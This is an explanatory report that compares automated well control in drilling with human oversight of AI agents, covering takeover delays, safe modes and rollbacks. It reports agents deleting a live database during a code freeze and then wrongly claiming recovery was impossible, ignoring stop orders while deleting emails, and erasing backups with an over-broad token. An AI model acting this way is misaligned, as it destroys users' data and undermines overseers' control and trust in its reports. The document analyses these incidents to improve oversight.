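The screen shows the current mode, but a single keystroke changes it, and someone with four sessions open may have them in different modes. Auto mode can also change its behaviour by itself. In Anthropic's published design, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval after the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. This resembles the autopilot's hidden switch, but it is much less dangerous because the agent becomes more restricted and the user learns of the change from the prompt.

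The company behind the agent can also change the default mode, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode standard on most of its plans. A user who missed the announcement might have waited for prompts that no longer appeared.

An update to the AI model is harder to notice because no setting has to change. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. If an updated agent interprets "clean up the project" more broadly than its predecessor did, the same instruction in the same mode can lead to different actions.

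*Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations* (Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues, 2025), a review of nine papers on the petroleum sector, includes the principle that a command should always produce the same, predictable response. AI agents don't meet this standard even when the model hasn't been updated, because the same instruction can lead to different actions on different runs. Developers can often choose a fixed version of a model, which at least prevents unrequested changes.

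Instructions can also be lost when an agent passes part of a task to a sub-agent, which is another run of an AI model with its own context (the text the model can take into account). The sub-agent may have only the main agent's task description to work from. If the user said "leave the billing code alone" an hour earlier and the description omits this, the sub-agent does not have that instruction. Permission rules are safer because sub-agents in Claude Code inherit them from the main session.

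Two sub-agents can also repeat the Gripen problem. Suppose a test expects a price with tax, but the program returns one without tax. One sub-agent changes the program to add the tax, while the other changes the test to expect a price without tax. Either change alone would have fixed the problem, but with both, the test still fails.

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

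Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

The agent later generated the explanation that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so the agent could still write to the database while Lemkin believed that changes had stopped. In the terms of the mud example, declaring the freeze updated the user's belief but not the machine's settings. A model checker would have found this mismatch after one event.

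This is one incident, and most of the details come from the person who suffered the loss. Unlike the pressure controller, which had no information about the new mud, the agent had received the instruction and acted against it.

### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced mode

An instruction in text influences what the model is likely to do. An enforced mode is a separate piece of software that refuses certain actions whatever the model produces. The difference matters most in long tasks. Suppose a model respects a freeze in 99.9% of the situations where it might break it (an invented figure), and that these situations are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through 1,000 of them without a violation is:

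0.999^1,000 = about 37%

So even a model that very reliably follows instructions would probably break the freeze at least once. A read-only database account would block the change all 1,000 times, unless the account itself had a fault.

The instruction can also disappear. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary may leave out a restriction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and wait for approval, but it began deleting emails without waiting. Yue wrote on X that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait.

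Anthropic's documentation warns of the same problem in auto mode. If the user writes "don't push", meaning don't upload the changes, the automatic check treats this as a reason to block the upload. But the check rereads the restriction from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove it. For a firm guarantee, the documentation recommends a rule that denies the action.

Enforced rules also have gaps. A rule against one deletion command may not stop the agent from writing a small program that deletes the same files. A read-only account is stronger because the database rejects the change, but it won't help if the agent finds the password to another account in the project's files. Some restrictions are also too vague to enforce. No permission setting corresponds to "don't change anything our customers would notice", so the user still has to put that in words.

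Even when a freeze is enforced, the user can still be wrong about what it covers. Someone may set up a read-only account for the test database and assume it covers the live one. The user can check by logging in with the agent's account, without the agent, and trying to change an unimportant record in the live database. If the change goes through, the freeze there is only an instruction. Asking the agent whether the freeze is on doesn't settle the question, nor does seeing it refuse a small change, because it may only be following the instruction.

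## How well people take over manual control

A driller who learns that the automatic choke stopped correcting the pressure ten minutes ago has to take over, and so does a user who sees an agent changing files during a freeze. Both start late and with an outdated picture of the system, and while they catch up, conditions in the well keep changing and the agent keeps acting.

### The stages of a takeover

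A takeover has four stages. For a kick that the automatic system has missed, they are:

1. **Noticing.** The driller sees that more mud is coming back than the pumps send down.
2. **Understanding.** The driller works out whether this is a kick, ballooning rock or a transfer between tanks.
3. **Choosing.** The driller decides whether to do a flow check or close the well at once.
4. **Acting.** The driller lifts the pipe, stops the machinery and closes the BOP.

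In practice, the stages don't always happen in order. A driller may do a flow check, for example, to understand what is happening, so the action comes before the understanding. But separating the stages is useful because they need different remedies. A louder alarm helps people notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't help people who have noticed it and are puzzled, like the crew of Deepwater Horizon.

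The takeover works if the four stages together take less time than the process allows. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on cars, aircraft, ships and trains, and found that road researchers measure the time needed and the time available most precisely. Their "time budget" usually runs from the request to take over until the collision that would otherwise follow. Their "takeover time" ends when the driver first steers or brakes.

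Measuring takeover time only up to the driller's first action would be a poor choice, because the well keeps flowing until the blowout preventer (BOP) has closed. Stopping the pumps can even speed up the inflow, since it removes the friction that was adding to the pressure in the well.

### What a delay costs during a kick

If fluid enters the well at a steady rate, the size of the kick is easy to calculate:

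volume of the kick = inflow rate × total delay

Fraser, Lindley and colleagues (2014), in *Early Kick Detection Methods and Technologies*, proposed that the industry record, for every kick, how much fluid has entered the well by the time the crew is sure it has a kick and how long the crew then takes to stop the inflow. They expected the time to be about the same for weak and strong kicks, since the crew follows the same procedure in each. A strong kick therefore lets in more fluid even if the crew is just as quick.

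Suppose fluid enters the well at 4 barrels per minute, about the rate in the simulated kick described earlier. The other figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | Prompt takeover | Late takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Understanding | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Choosing | 0.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Acting | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| **Total delay** | **4 minutes** | **13 minutes** |
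| **Volume of the kick** | **16 barrels** | **52 barrels** |

The driller who responds late handles the controls just as fast. Of the 36 extra barrels, 20 come from noticing the problem later, 12 from taking longer to understand it, and 4 from hesitating over what to do.

If the crew can safely shut in and remove a kick of up to 40 barrels, an inflow of 4 barrels per minute gives them 40 ÷ 4 = 10 minutes. The prompt driller acts with 6 minutes to spare, and the late one acts 3 minutes after the limit. The real difference in kick size would probably be larger, because a kick tends to accelerate. If the inflow started at 4 barrels per minute and rose by half a barrel per minute every minute, the two kicks would be 20 and 94 barrels.

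A driller who relies on the level in the mud tanks can't respond this quickly. Fraser and colleagues estimate that the tanks reliably show a gain only once it reaches about 10 barrels, and the returning mud often takes two minutes or more to reach them. At 4 barrels per minute, 10 barrels take two and a half minutes to enter the well. If the mud takes another two minutes to arrive, 18 barrels have entered the well by the time the tanks reliably show the gain.

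A meter on the return flow avoids this lag. According to Fraser and colleagues, it could detect a kick of about 3 barrels during drilling, or 5 while the crew adds a length of pipe. These figures are partly educated guesses, since few companies had published suitable data. Fraser and colleagues also estimate that 70% of kicks in the Gulf of Mexico happen during such connections, far above the 25% in the deepwater count mentioned earlier. The 70% estimate relies partly on experienced drillers' guesses, so it doesn't settle which figure is right.

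Better meters also don't guarantee a prompt takeover. Fraser and colleagues know of large kicks on rigs that had better meters. Either the meter wasn't working, the data didn't reach the people who needed it, or those people didn't respond properly. Some crews relied completely on the meter and ignored the tanks, with serious consequences.

### Drillers and students in simulators

We have little evidence on how long the four stages take on a rig. JPT's *Automation Reduces Human Error in Influx Detection and Well Control* describes stress tests on drillers, done as groundwork for a system that helps with kick detection, spacing out and preparing the shut-in. The tests were meant to find out which parts of the job needed automation, and the article's stated objective is to prove that automation helps with human factors. Such tests can show where drillers struggle under pressure, but they are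 weaker evidence on takeover, because a driller who has been running the well by hand already knows how it has just been behaving.

Raza, Salehi and colleagues (2019), in *Situational awareness measurement in a simulation-based training framework*, tested 13 engineering students in a simulated well control incident, using knowledge tests, eye tracking, voice recordings and checklists. Students who knew the current state of the well, such as the pressure readings and the depth of the bit, did better overall at preventing a blowout. The study also suggests that overconfident people may do especially badly.

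Both results are plausible, but 13 people are too few to establish either. Better students may also have both known more and acted better, without one causing the other.

In *On alert*, a group from Texas A&M and the University of Texas had senior petroleum engineering students drill and trip in a simulator, with and without a kick or a loss of mud. The students rated their own situation awareness lower when either failure occurred. They handled losses of mud more accurately than kicks. They were equally accurate in drilling and tripping, but responded more slowly to failures during drilling, perhaps because those failures take different steps to resolve.

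The lower ratings are hard to interpret. The questionnaire covers attention, concentration and task complexity, so a score can fall because the situation became more demanding, even if the student still knew the state of the well. The researchers called for studies with more experienced operators.

There appears to be no published controlled study of experienced drillers taking over after automated well control fails, which is the central gap in the evidence. Comparisons such as Bond's, in which automatic shut-in beats manual shut-in, don't fill it because the automation works in all of them. The students weren't relying on an automatic system that then failed, either.

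A small study could fill part of the gap. Experienced drillers would use a detector that works for several sessions and then misses a kick without warning, while a second group would face the same kick without ever having had a detector. The researchers would record the time of each stage and the volume of the kick at shut-in. The results would show whether the delay is seconds or many minutes, though the study wouldn't reproduce months of reliable operation.

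### What drivers need to catch up

Researchers have studied takeover in cars much more thoroughly. In one study cited by Papadimitriou and colleagues, inexperienced drivers who had been doing something else needed about 8 seconds after taking over before they spotted hidden hazards as well as people who had been driving all along. In later studies, experienced middle-aged drivers needed 4 to 6 seconds.

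Some kinds of knowledge take longer to rebuild than others. In another experiment, people watched short videos of motorway traffic and then reproduced what they had seen. As viewing time increased, they placed more cars correctly up to 7 seconds and judged distances better up to 12 seconds, while the improvement in their speed estimates showed no sign of levelling off. This is a problem for a driller, who mostly needs to know how fast things are changing and cannot get a rate from a single look at the tank level.

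Saghafian and colleagues give a longer figure, writing that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over. They attribute this to a 2019 review of automated driving by Biondi and two co-authors. The number probably comes from research on distraction. In 2015, researchers at the University of Utah reported that drivers could remain distracted for up to 27 seconds after giving their car a voice command. Those drivers had been steering by hand throughout. If so, the figure measures how long distraction can last and shouldn't be used as an estimate of takeover time.

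None of these numbers applies directly to a rig. Drillers usually have minutes to respond, rather than the seconds a motorist has. But they have to infer a kick from a few surface readings, whereas a motorist can see the obstacle.

#### A quick takeover can be a bad one

Road researchers also measure the quality of a takeover, for example by how steadily the driver steers afterwards. Drivers who get less warning tend to react sooner but worse. In one simulator study, drivers responded to planned and emergency handovers in about the same time, but steered better after the planned ones. In another, distracted drivers braked as quickly as people driving by hand but were slower to check the side mirror, so they reacted before they knew what was around them.

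The drilling equivalent would be a driller who closes a pipe ram within seconds of the alarm without first lifting the pipe into position, so the ram may not seal. This takeover would look excellent if only the driller's speed were measured. The response time that Fraser and colleagues propose is a better measure because it runs until the inflow has stopped.

The transport review also found that people take over faster in response to sounds and vibrations than to visual warnings. This may apply less well on a rig like Deepsea Aberdeen, where another sound would compete with an alarm every 20 seconds.

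### Failures that an autopilot hides

In an automated car, a request to take over usually alerts the driver to the problem. Drillers are more likely to face a fault that the automation masks, and the closest evidence on such faults comes from ships and aircraft.

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a simulator study in which deck officers had to notice a subtle autopilot failure while filling in a questionnaire. Five of the six officers with prior training noticed it, compared with one of the six without. In a separate interview study, ship operators described near-accidents in which the automation had failed and they had regained control. Most had recognized that something was wrong and followed a predefined procedure, even when their awareness of the situation was poor. Because the interviews covered only successful recoveries, they can't show how often this works. They do suggest that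 a good procedure can let people act before they fully understand the problem, as when a driller shuts in the well first and investigates afterwards.

Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot faced two gradual problems, a failing engine and a build-up of ice, once flying by hand and once on autopilot. As the ice made the nose rise, the autopilot pushed it back down by slowly moving the control column forward. The aircraft flew normally until the column could go no further, and then it began to stall.

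With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two apparently noticed late because they had been correcting the problem without realizing it. On average, pilots noticed the ice after 78 seconds on autopilot and 70 seconds by hand, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They noticed the engine failure after an average of about 20 seconds in both conditions. Most pilots on autopilot spotted the failure on an engine gauge, whereas no display showed the ice.

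The strongest predictor of how early pilots noticed the problem was whether they kept their hands on the column during the autopilot flight with ice. Of the thirteen who did, only two failed to notice it before the stall, compared with six of the seven who didn't. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to hold the column.

Pilots who noticed a problem didn't always identify its cause. Every pilot correctly diagnosed the engine failure, but only six named ice as a plausible cause of the other problem. Many suspected a jammed control surface or shifted cargo. The pilots were in an unfamiliar cockpit and had been told to call out anything odd, so their times might be quite different on an ordinary flight.

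An automatic choke could hide a kick in the same way, because its corrections keep the pressure reading close to the target. The clearest sign of trouble may then be the choke's position, which a driller has little reason to watch while the pressure looks right. When the choke reaches its limit, the driller takes over a well that has been getting worse for some time.

A display of recent changes might help. In another maritime simulator study in the transport review, people monitored a set of values while doing a second task. They did as well as people without the second task when a tool flagged values that had changed too much over time, but significantly worse without the tool.

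### Repairing an agent's work

A user who takes over from an AI agent usually has to find where the agent went wrong and repair the result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people do this with five tasks, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most went back to the start of the agent's record and read forward until they found the error, then corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it.

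The later the user checks, the more there is to redo. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps of half a minute each and makes a mistake at step 12 (invented figures). If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 19 steps, which takes 9.5 minutes, but if the user also checks after step 15, it has to redo only 4, which takes 2 minutes. If the extra check takes a minute and the user spots the mistake, checking saves time on average only when the chance of such a mistake is above about 13% (1 ÷ 7.5).

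Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks on this principle and tested it with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their errors. Scheduled checks cut the time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The researchers assumed that agents fail most long tasks, which isn't true of today's best agents. If agents made fewer errors, the best schedule would have fewer checks, and users would get less practice at repairs.

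Finding an agent's mistake can be harder than correcting it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, people could edit the agent's plan and take over the browser at any time, but they and the agent still got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium tickets with annual passes. One participant who ordered food read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

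The team then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With groups this small, the exact effects are uncertain, but they are a reason not to judge an oversight tool by speed alone.

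In some experiments, a second AI agent takes over instead of a person. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), agents continued interrupted programming tasks, either with only the files or with a record of what the previous agent had done. In repeated runs with one model, the record cut the median number of actions by 43 to 59%, but the share of tasks solved rose much less. A good record seems to help more with avoiding repeated work than with solving the hard part of the problem. People may well benefit differently, since they read far more slowly.

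*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests AI agents that take over a task with an earlier error in it. The agent gets no warning, a warning that an error exists, or the error's type and location. The gap between the first two conditions measures how much not noticing the error hurts performance, and the gap between the last two measures how much not knowing where to look hurts it. Researchers could run the same comparison with drillers and a faulty well control system.

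### The email agent that wouldn't stop

Taking over also requires a control that works. In the February 2026 incident described earlier, the agent OpenClaw began clearing Summer Yue's inbox after losing her instruction to wait. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it, according to her post, which Kamal Ahmed (2026) quotes in his Fortune column *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

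Yue's messages, as reproduced on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison (2026), show how the minutes passed:

- **6:00 pm:** She asks the agent to describe what it is doing.
- **6:01 pm:** She tells it not to do that.
- **6:02 pm:** She tells it to stop and do nothing.
- **6:03 pm:** She orders it to stop in capital letters.

Meanwhile the agent went on issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone.

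Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do within about a minute. She lost the rest of the time acting on her decision, because she tried to stop the agent with a chat message. Like the code freeze at Replit, such a message is only an instruction, and some software doesn't deliver it until the agent has finished what it is doing. Yue finally stopped the agent by ending the program on the computer.

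Accounts of the damage differ. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200 emails were irreversibly deleted. In the exchange quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds. Archived emails aren't lost, so the lasting harm may have been smaller. All the accounts are based on Yue's posts, and there is no independent log.

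Yue called it a rookie mistake and said weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. She had tested whether the agent would wait. Users also need to test whether they can stop it using whatever device they will have at hand.

Stopping an agent doesn't always end the problem. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over its work, and notes that both depend on what happens to actions already under way. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not recall the technicians already on the road.

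Some users avoid a rushed takeover by stepping in early. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people sometimes stop an agent before it makes a mistake. They are more likely to do so when they couldn't undo the mistake or when the agent has already failed at the task. Someone whose agent has always worked has less reason to step in early.

### Failures that are too fast or too well hidden

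Wang and colleagues classified 695 publicly reported incidents with AI systems. Three of their categories correspond to stages of a manual takeover. The last column shows the number of incidents in which the AI was leading the task rather than answering or assisting a person at each step.

| What went wrong | Incidents | AI was leading the task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had consequences | 152 | 38 |
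| People could see the problem but had no time to prevent it | 60 | 54 |
| People tried to stop the AI or hand over to a human, and it didn't work | 42 | 17 |

These figures are not failure rates, because public databases over-represent incidents that make the news and one incident can count in several rows. The databases also omit errors nobody has discovered yet, so the first row is probably the most incomplete. Still, it is striking that an AI was leading the task in 90% of the cases where people had no time to act.

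In one of these cases, in April 2026, a coding agent doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes rental management software, erased the company's live database and its backups. It used an access token that was meant for managing web addresses but also permitted deletions. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident in a post on X. Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage.

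An inexperienced driver needs about nine seconds after taking over just to start spotting hazards again. In the same time, a person watching the agent's log would have had to read the command, realize it applied to the live database, and find the stop button. Even then, the request would already have reached another company's server, so stopping the agent might not have cancelled it.

A kick grows over time, but a single command can do all its damage at once, and deleting a whole database can be as quick as deleting one file, so reacting faster helps little. An approval prompt helps in principle because it gives people unlimited time to decide, but the planted-command experiment showed that they often don't use it. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the loss even if nobody had been watching.

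Other failures leave days to react, but nobody knows they have happened. An agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went online with this flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. The program ran without an error message, and the publishing process did not test whether the right people could get in.

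An error stays hidden when its result looks correct. People notice a deleted database as soon as a customer tries to log in, but a wrong tax rate in an invoicing program can go unnoticed until an accountant compares the totals.

The kick formula applies to these slow failures too. In an invented example, if the program sends 40 wrong invoices a day, the company has 600 to correct after 15 days. Late repairs are harder because by then customers have paid, staff have used the totals in reports, and the agent may have built other features on the faulty code. Restoring an old backup would remove 15 days of good work along with the error, so somebody has to separate the two by hand.

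## Putting the system in a safe state before handing over control

If a supervisor can't take over quickly enough, engineers can try to buy time by having the automation bring the system into a safe state before it hands over control. People can leave a system in a safe state for a while without things getting worse, so a driller who needs ten minutes to understand the well would have that time.

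### Three layers of protection

*Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* describes three layers of protection for a rig that drills by itself:

1. **Limits on every command** (safe operating envelopes). The system continuously calculates how fast the machines may safely run and reduces any command that goes too far, whether it comes from the driller or the automation.
2. **Fault detection, mitigation and recovery.** When a reading becomes abnormal, the system first limits the damage and then tries to cure the problem.
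3. **Safe mode management.** If the recovery fails, or a machine or data link breaks down, the system puts the rig in a condition that shouldn't immediately make the well worse. The driller then takes over.

The limits in the first layer change with conditions in the well. For example, mud sets to a gel while the pumps are off, and restarting them too quickly can cause a pressure surge that cracks the rock. The system calculates how long to wait before speeding up the pumps further, because a fixed wait would be too long for some wells and too short for others.

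The third layer exists because the researchers expect the driller's situation awareness to be very low while the automation is in control. They cite earlier research for this and didn't measure it themselves.

### A drill string that catches on debris

Suppose the system is lifting the drill string (the length of pipe with the bit at the end) and pieces of drilled rock have piled up around it. The first layer limits the lifting speed so that the rising string doesn't lower the pressure enough to draw in a kick. This limit doesn't prevent the string from catching on the rock.

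The second layer compares the load on the hoist with a calculated maximum. If the load exceeds it, the system immediately reverses the motion so that the pipe doesn't jam. With an expected load of 100 tons and a margin of 2, for example, it would reverse when the load passed 102 tons. The bit may not move at first, because steel pipe stretches. An extra 20 tons of pull stretches 13,000 feet of ordinary 5-inch pipe by more than three feet. The system calculates how far it has to lower the top of the string to get the bit moving, and stops there.

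Next, it tries to clean the hole by moving the string up and down while rotating it and pumping mud. If the load stays normal, drilling continues. If the load is erratic or too high again, the third layer puts the rig in a safe mode and the driller takes over.

The right response depends on the fault. When debris blocks the flow of mud, the system reduces the pump rate, lifts the bit to avoid producing more debris, and watches how the pressure responds. It stops the pumps completely only if no safe flow is possible, because the moving mud carries the debris out of the hole. For the third layer, one software module therefore tracks what the rig is doing, and another selects suitable actions.

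The calculated maximum load depends on an estimate of the friction in the hole, which goes out of date as conditions change. If the estimate is too low, the system interrupts the work unnecessarily, while if it is too high, the hoist can pull dangerously hard before the system intervenes. The system can improve the estimate by lifting and lowering the string without rotating it, but this friction test can itself get the pipe stuck.

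Some faults develop so fast that only the rig's own control system can respond in time, according to Cayeux, Macpherson and colleagues (2023), in *Drilling Systems Automation*. The control system may lack the information it needs to set the right limits, so other software has to supply those limits in advance.

### What the researchers tested

The researchers ran their system on a virtual rig, which combined a detailed well simulator with an industrial drilling control system. It drilled a section about 1,000 feet long. Along the way it chose between drilling at full speed, drilling more slowly, cleaning the hole and testing the friction, and looked for the plan with the lowest expected time:

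expected time = time for the planned actions + the sum, over all possible incidents, of (chance of the incident × time to fix it)

Suppose drilling on takes 10 hours and carries a 20% chance of an incident that takes 15 hours to fix. The expected time is 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 13 hours. If cleaning the hole first takes half an hour and reduces the chance to 5%, the expected time is 10.5 + 0.05 × 15 = 11.25 hours, so the system cleans the hole. (These figures are invented.)

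In the published examples, the system cleaned the hole when its condition seemed poor and ran a friction test when the estimate was uncertain. No driller took over in any of the examples. The study did not cover well control, MPD, tripping or adding pipe, so it provides no evidence about safe modes during a kick.

The researchers also don't specify how long a safe mode must last. Even with an immediate warning, the late driller in the earlier example would need 5.5 minutes to understand the problem and choose a response, so a safe mode that lasted five minutes would be too short.

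NORCE's *Autonomous drilling* reports a later demonstration on a full-scale test rig, where the system drilled a 500-meter well by itself. This goes well beyond a simulator test, but because nobody had to intervene, it provides little evidence about the handover.

NORCE researchers returned to the subject in a 2026 article on human oversight of AI-based drilling, which Havtil has summarized. Rodica Mihai, one of the researchers, describes safe mode management as an alternative to shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. The article includes three hypothetical scenarios:

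- An autonomous drilling system makes decisions based on uncertain data, and the driller has too little insight into them to step in on time.
- An operator supervises an AI-based MPD system but can't see the basis for its decisions, and loses track of the situation.
- A planning tool based on a language model makes errors in a plan, and its users don't understand the tool's limitations.

Thought experiments like these can't show how likely each failure is, but they suggest that safe modes are limited because they start only after something detects a fault. In the planning scenario, the rig could carry out the wrong plan while every command stayed within its limits, so the safe mode might never start.

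Mihai also notes that systems built on different data and models may assess the same situation differently, and asks how software could detect this. Such a disagreement might be a good trigger for a safe mode, because it points to an error that neither system has found by itself.

### When closing the well does harm

For a kick, the usual safe state is a closed well, provided the crew has lined enough of the hole with casing, which is steel pipe cemented into the rock. Below the casing, only bare rock holds the pressure, and rock near the surface is weak.

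Suppose the casing ends at 1,000 feet, where the rock cracks at 624 psi, and the crew draws in gas at 2,500 feet with a pressure of 1,170 psi. (The figures are invented.) If the 1,500 feet between the gas and the casing are still full of mud weighing 9 pounds per gallon, the pressure at the end of the casing after a shut-in is:

1,170 − 0.052 × 9 × 1,500 = 468 psi

The rock holds if the mud is still in place. But if gas has replaced the mud, there is almost no weight to subtract from the pressure below, and nearly 1,170 psi reaches rock that cracks at 624 psi. Shutting in the well can therefore be safe early in a kick but crack the rock a few minutes later.

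*Identifying Crater Potential Improves Shallow Gas Kick Control* describes what can happen when a well is closed during a shallow gas kick. In the best case, the pressure settles at a safe value. In a worse case, the gas breaks out underground and stays there. In the worst case, it breaks through to the sea floor and forms a crater, possibly under the rig. The alternative is to leave the well open and send the gas away from the rig through large pipes called a diverter, but this gives up the benefits of a closed well.

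Diverting the gas doesn't guarantee safety either. BSEE's *Shallow Gas Blowouts* (1975) describes a rig that hit gas after drilling to 1,150 feet. The crew diverted it through two 6-inch lines, but gas also broke out around the outermost pipe. Everyone got off safely before the rig capsized. The Minerals Management Service's *Successful Diverter System Operation to Control Shallow Gas Flow* (1983) describes a crew that diverted the gas, shut down all power and evacuated the platform. The hole plugged itself after about ten minutes.

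Neither crew could put the well in a safe state. They could only lose control in a less dangerous way while people left. An automatic system that closes the well after every kick would be dangerous at this stage of drilling. Someone has to enter the casing depth or switch the system to a different response until the casing is deep enough.

#### The cost of a false shut-in

A needless shut-in wastes rig time, and it has physical risks too. The pipe can stick when it stops moving, and the crew has to restart the pumps carefully to avoid a pressure surge. Whether a company should accept these costs depends on how likely an alarm is to be real. Automatic shut-in is worthwhile on average if the chance of a real kick is above this level:

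break-even chance = cost of a false shut-in ÷ (cost of a false shut-in + loss prevented in a real kick)

If a false shut-in costs $60,000 and a prompt shut-in during a real kick prevents an average loss of $2 million (both figures are invented), an alarm should close the well only when the chance of a real kick is above 2.9%, or about 1 in 34. The kick alarm that was real 1 time in 212 therefore shouldn't close the well, but the improved one that was real 1 time in 22 should.

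The answer depends heavily on the loss prevented, which nobody knows well because it includes a small chance of disaster. If 1 in 100 prompt shut-ins prevented a $10 billion blowout, the average loss prevented would be $100 million, and even the 1-in-212 alarm would justify closing the well. A company could defend either policy with plausible numbers.

Statoil had the driller decide whether to shut in the well. In *Automatic well control system designed to remove guesswork in kick detection*, Mazerov quotes Statoil researcher John-Morten Godhavn as saying that shut-in "should not be fully automatic". In a flow-loop test, the system detected the gas in less than a minute. The driller confirmed the alarm, stopped the pump and closed the well within two minutes overall.

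At 4 barrels per minute, waiting an extra minute lets in 4 barrels, which seems acceptable if it avoids false shut-ins. But a driller in a test is probably waiting for the alarm, and one on a working rig may respond more slowly. To limit the damage from a slow response, the system could prompt the driller, then close the well after a countdown of, say, 60 seconds without an answer. Safe Influx's system has similar timed delays and a driller's veto.

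### Undoing an agent's actions

An AI agent can have the same three layers. Restricted permissions limit its commands, and so does a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent from reaching anything important. If a test fails, the software can roll back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, and let the agent try again. If the agent keeps failing, the software can pause it and call the user.

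How much protection an action needs depends on whether somebody can undo it:

| Kind of action | Example | What repair involves | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a program whose earlier versions are saved | Restoring the old version, in seconds | A checkpoint before the change |
| Recoverable at a cost | Deleting an order database that has a nightly backup | Restoring the backup and re-entering the orders since then | A backup that the agent can't reach |
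| Irreversible | Emailing a confidential contract to a competitor | Limiting the damage, since the competitor has read it | No access to email, or a person's approval |

Whether a command can be undone depends on the system it runs on as well as the command itself. Jason Lemkin recovered the database that Replit's agent had deleted because the rollback worked. PocketOS's agent erased the backups along with the database, which made the deletion much harder to undo.

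The amount of data lost in a recovery also depends on how old the backup is. If a shop takes 50 orders an hour around the clock and backs up once a day, a deletion at a random time loses an average of 12 hours of orders, or 600. With hourly backups, the average loss is 25 orders.

A rollback restores only what the checkpoint recorded. If the agent changed both a program and its database but the checkpoint covers only the program's files, a rollback leaves the old program with the changed database, and the two may not work together. A rollback also doesn't undo emails or payments already sent.

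Delaying an irreversible action, such as sending an email, can give the user time to cancel it. If an email is held for ten minutes and the user checks the outbox at one random moment each hour, they have a 1 in 6 chance of seeing it before it is sent. If they recognize half of the harmful emails they see (an invented figure), the delay stops about 8% of harmful emails. A notification would help more than a longer delay if it made the user look, but too many notifications would bring back the alarm problem.

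An automatic pause works well against damage that builds up gradually. If Summer Yue's email agent had needed permission after every 20 deletions, it would have stopped at 20 instead of continuing while she ran to her computer. A limit like this would not have protected PocketOS, where a single command did the damage.

Pausing can also do harm, as closing a well can. Suppose an agent takes an online shop offline, moves its data to a new server and then reopens it. A pause after the first step leaves the shop closed until somebody notices. The safe response is to reopen the old site before pausing. Database transactions solve a small version of this problem by making either all of a set of changes or none of them. An agent's task often involves several systems that no single transaction covers, so somebody has to plan the safe stopping points.

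We know little about how often these protections work. Successful rollbacks are rarely reported, so we can't calculate a success rate from incident reports. The evidence on agents that stop to ask for help has a similar gap. Anthropic's usage data show that its agent asks more questions on complex tasks, but not whether it asks before the mistakes that matter. To find out, researchers would have to count both the failures where the agent didn't ask first and the questions it didn't need to ask.

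### Language models in a simulated chemical plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let language models handle faults in a simulated acetone plant. An agent could change a controller's target within a set range, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, use auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. Eleven protective interlocks could override the agent, and it could not change or bypass them. These independent automatic functions act when a pressure, temperature or liquid level passes a limit, and six of them stop the plant.

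The safe state here is a plant stop, so a bad decision by the agent mainly results in lost production. However, the interlocks don't always stop everything. At the first high-pressure limit, they cut the reactor's heating and open the gas vents but keep the feed flowing, because the feed and its reaction absorb heat. They restrict the feed only if the pressure keeps rising.

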